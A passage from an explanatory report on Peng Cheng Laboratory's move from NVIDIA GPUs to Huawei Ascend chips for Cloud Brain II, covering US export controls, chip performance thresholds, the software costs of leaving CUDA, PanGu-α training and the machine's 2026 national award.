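Cloud Brain II was therefore more specialized than Cloud Brain I. Gao's slides list the Ascend 910's speed for 16-bit numbers and for integers, but not for 64-bit numbers, so Cloud Brain I may have been better for scientific simulations.

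In November 2020, Cloud Brain II came first in the IO500 storage ranking, with about four times the score of the previous year's winner. It also won a separate contest limited to ten nodes, with a score of 1,129.75. The laboratory, Huawei and Tsinghua University ran the tests together. IO500 measures how fast a system reads and writes data and handles large numbers of files, so these results don't measure the speed of Huawei's AI chips.

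### How the choice fits with US export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the main US export rules for commercial technology. It also publishes the Entity List, which names organizations that cannot receive US-controlled goods without a license.

| Date | Cloud Brain machines | US controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cloud Brain I starts | |
| May 2019 | | Huawei joins the Entity List |
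| June 2019 | | Sugon and four other Chinese computing organizations join it |
| November 2019 | Cloud Brain II Phase 1 launches | |
| May 2020 | | Controls extend to some foreign-made goods for Huawei |
| September–October 2020 | Installation and trial operation of Cloud Brain II | |
| April 2021 | | The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen joins the Entity List |
| October 2022 | | First limits on AI chips by performance |
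| November 2023 | | Revised limits take effect |
| January 2025 | | Peng Cheng Laboratory joins the Entity List |

Huawei's place on the US Entity List cannot directly explain the switch, because the listing did not stop NVIDIA from selling GPUs to Peng Cheng Laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put Huawei on the list. According to a later notice from the bureau, the listing took effect on May 16, 2019 and also covered 68 affiliates outside the United States. American companies then needed a license to sell US-controlled goods to Huawei.

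A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended the controls to certain goods made outside the United States, if the seller knew they were going to Huawei. This threatened the Ascend 910, because although Huawei had designed the chip, TSMC made the early version in Taiwan and relied on American technology to do so. Gao's slides mention the chip's 7-nanometer manufacturing process but not the manufacturer. Cloud Brain II was installed four months after the rule, so TSMC probably made its chips before the restrictions took full effect, though no known source confirms this.

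The United States added the laboratory itself to the Entity List on January 6, 2025, more than five years after the launch of Phase 1. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) gives one set of reasons for listing seven Chinese institutions, including the laboratory. The bureau accuses them of obtaining or trying to obtain American goods to help modernize China's armed forces, and of ties to activities such as hypersonic weapons development. The document does not specify which institution did what or mention the Cloud Brain machines.

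*Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a different military connection. The laboratory hosts a large cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks and defenses, where the Chinese military is thought to train.

The listing covers all US-controlled goods, however slow or old, and the bureau's policy is to refuse licenses by default. Since January 2025, the laboratory has therefore had little prospect of legally importing even a replacement V100.

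### Would the chip rules have covered Cloud Brain I?

Neither the V100 nor the whole cluster reached the US export limits set in 2022 or 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest result.

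The V100's highest score is 2,000 (125 × 16), and its connection runs at 300 gigabytes per second. It was at less than half the limit for performance and half the limit for data exchange. The A100 reached both limits, with a score of 4,992 (312 teraflops × 16 bits) and a connection that runs at 600 gigabytes per second.

The revised rule took effect on November 16, 2023 and dropped the data exchange test, as National Law Review explains. It added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The purpose was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The thresholds appear in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, and in a report by Export Compliance Daily. Taken together, they cover a data-center chip with any of the following:

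- a score of at least 4,800
- a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

*NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) gives the V100's area as 815 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.45. That is too low for the third condition, and the chip's score of 2,000 is too low for the other two. The margin was fairly small, because the rule would have covered a V100 with 150 teraflops instead of 125.

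The whole cluster was much further from the limit. The 2022 rule also restricted US goods for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The usual figure for Cloud Brain I is also 100 petaflops, but almost certainly at 16 bits. Even with 800 V100s, the machine would have had 6.2 petaflops at 64 bits and 12.6 at 32 bits, about a sixteenth of either limit. With 160 V100s, it would have had about an eightieth.

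It is less clear whether Cloud Brain II meets this definition. Its Ascend chips would each need to deliver about 49 teraflops at 32 bits for the machine to reach the limit, and Gao's slides don't list a 32-bit rating.

### Which explanation fits best?

The laboratory may have chosen Huawei chips because it feared losing access to American ones. In February 2015, the United States put four Chinese supercomputing organizations on the Entity List because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear explosives. In June 2019, it added five more organizations involved in high-performance computing, including Sugon, which had built Shenzhen's older supercomputer, Nebulae. A state laboratory planning a 1,000-petaflop machine could reasonably expect similar treatment.

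In November 2019, Huawei was the riskier supplier. Sun (2025) writes that the sanctions had pushed its supply chain to the limit "almost overnight" that spring. NVIDIA could still sell to the laboratory, while Huawei depended on a foreign factory that the United States soon put under pressure. The laboratory also later acquired A100s, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, so it had not given up on American GPUs. If concern about supply influenced the decision, the concern was probably about the longer term.

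The partners did not mention US controls in their public statements at the launch. Hou Jinlong, a Huawei senior vice president, linked the project to the company's new strategy for its Kunpeng and Ascend chips and said "we're proud to see Atlas 900 selected". Michael Ma, who ran Huawei's intelligent computing business, said the partnership would "drive faster intelligent transformation across industries". These remarks were promotional, so the lack of any mention of the controls is weak evidence that the controls played no part.

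The clearest official statement of a supply motive came in 2026, after the machine won a national award. 熊 reports that the project had tackled "chokepoint" (卡脖子) technologies, a common Chinese term for technologies that foreign suppliers can cut off, and had ended others' control over China's access to advanced AI computing. By then the United States had restricted AI chips for almost four years, so the report may reflect the project's later significance as much as its founders' intentions in 2019.

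National policy is a somewhat better-supported explanation. Gao presents Cloud Brain II as a response to national strategy, but does not say in the slides that this strategy required Chinese chips. The hardware also suggests a policy motive, because the laboratory replaced the x86 processors as well as the GPUs, which would have been unnecessary if it had only wanted a faster accelerator. Gao gives a technical reason, a better balance between the two kinds of chip, and Huawei may have sold them as a package, but the choice also fits a laboratory that wanted an all-Chinese system.

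The English caption in the slides overstates this independence by saying that the platform uses "self-designed chips". The Chinese text says only that the chips are specially designed (特别设计).

Huawei also had much to gain. It had launched the Ascend 910 chip in 2019 and had just released the Atlas 900, so it needed someone to run thousands of the chips together and show that they worked. A state laboratory in Huawei's home city was an obvious candidate. Global Times describes the machine as a joint project, which fits this explanation, but no known source states the price or whether Huawei offered a discount.

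The Ascend's speed made the choice easier to defend. Gao rated it at twice the speed of a V100, so the laboratory needed 4,096 Ascends to reach a peak that would have taken about 8,400 V100s. Huawei also said that the Atlas 900 had trained a standard image recognition network in 59.8 seconds, 10 seconds faster than the previous record.

Huawei's advantage appears smaller in later test results. In Gao's slides, 256 Ascends trained the language model BERT in 2.69 minutes on the AI benchmark MLPerf, while 256 V100s took 3.77 minutes, which makes the Ascends about 1.4 times as fast. The results come from different rounds of the benchmark, so software differences may explain part of the gap. On an image recognition task with 1,024 chips, the Ascends took 0.65 minutes and NVIDIA's A100s took 0.58. Huawei's chip therefore had an advantage over the V100 in 2019, but NVIDIA was selling a faster one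 before Cloud Brain II was complete, so speed alone does not explain why the laboratory stayed with Huawei.

### What it cost to leave CUDA

Changing chips also meant changing software. AI researchers usually write in a framework such as TensorFlow rather than program the chip directly. On NVIDIA hardware, TensorFlow relies on CUDA for ready-made GPU routines. On Huawei's chips, CANN takes the place of CUDA, and Huawei offers its own framework, MindSpore.

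To move a program to MindSpore, developers must rewrite the model and replace any custom CUDA routines. They must then check that the results are still accurate, since small numerical differences can add up during training, and adjust the program until it runs fast enough.

NVIDIA had a long head start in software. In a December 2019 data sheet, NVIDIA (2019) lists support for every major deep learning framework and more than 600 scientific applications. The laboratory and its partners had to build a comparable library for the Ascend. Gao describes a campaign in the first half of 2021 in which developers moved models to MindSpore in batches, then tuned and tested them. Three rounds produced more than 70 models, which Gao says was over 60% of the models developers had moved to MindSpore's public collection. The collection therefore had little more than a hundred such models well over a year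 after Phase 1 launched.

Projects that ran only on CUDA were still a problem in 2024, when an OpenI user complained about them. In 2025, Huawei promised to make its Mind series tools fully open source by the end of that year.

The best example of what the new system could do is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that the laboratory and Huawei trained on Cloud Brain II. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes three versions, the largest with 207 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 2,048 Ascend 910s, half the machine, using MindSpore and CANN. At 16 bits, those chips have a combined peak of about 524 petaflops, over five times the usual figure for Cloud Brain I. Training a model this large was a reason to want a bigger machine, but not specifically one with Huawei chips.

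The model was too large for any one chip. Its parameters alone took up about 750 gigabytes, while each chip had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times more memory than storage does. Zeng and colleagues therefore divided the work in several ways at once:

- They split the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and placed the groups on different servers.
- They divided the calculations within each layer among the eight chips of a server, where the connections are fastest.
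- They ran 16 copies of this arrangement on different portions of the text.

Sixteen groups of eight chips, multiplied by 16 copies, make up the 2,048 chips. To save memory, the system also divided some of the stored training data among the copies and recalculated certain intermediate results instead of storing them.

MindSpore handled much of this automatically. Developers could mark how to divide each part of an ordinary single-chip program, and the software added the communication between chips. All jobs ran through ModelArts, Huawei's cloud platform, so for this project the laboratory depended on Huawei for the management software as well as the chips.

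PanGu-α showed that Cloud Brain II could train a very large model, but it didn't show that the model was as good as its size suggested. The team had prepared 1.1 terabytes of text. Partway through training, it cut the number of chips to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. Zeng and colleagues write that the models were "under-trained" at the end, because their prediction errors were still falling. They tested only the two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, on Chinese language tasks with few or no examples.

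### The 2026 award and Cloud Brain III

Chinese newspapers say Cloud Brain II greatly influenced the country's AI industry. Reporting on the national award of July 8, 2026, 熊 writes that the project led to 25 computing centers in Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and helped bring total shipments of the relevant Chinese chips to over a million. Companies such as iFlytek and China Mobile built more than ten clusters with at least 10,000 Ascends each. 熊 also says the project supported more than half of China's large AI models.

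These claims come from coverage celebrating the award and do not separate the machine's influence from that of Huawei's sales efforts or the US restrictions, which left Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives. 南方日报 reports that Cloud Brain II had supported the training of nearly a thousand Chinese models, while 钟 (2026), in *2025年度国家科学技术奖揭晓，广东这些高校和单位传捷报！*, puts the number at over a thousand. 钟 also cites first places on IO500 and AIPerf500, but the AIPerf500 ranking is weaker as outside recognition because the laboratory helped create the AIPerf benchmark.

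China's chip production still lags behind NVIDIA's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of NVIDIA's H100, which began shipping in 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. The laboratory's switch may have helped China build AI systems without American chips, but those systems still need many more chips to do the same work as systems that use NVIDIA's.

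南方日报 reports that outside users get 70% of Cloud Brain II's computing time, and that the machine is the main hub of a network linking more than 40 computing clusters in over 20 cities. Cloud Brain III is planned to reach 16,000 petaflops, but the newspaper doesn't name its chip or say what numerical precision the figure assumes. If the figure is for 16-bit numbers, as the figures for the earlier machines are, it is 160 times the one usually given for Cloud Brain I.

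In June 2026, Cloud Brain III came first on both the overall and the research lists of IO500. According to 南方日报, this was the laboratory's twelfth win in a row. The ranking appears twice a year, so the run began with Cloud Brain II's first win in November 2020.
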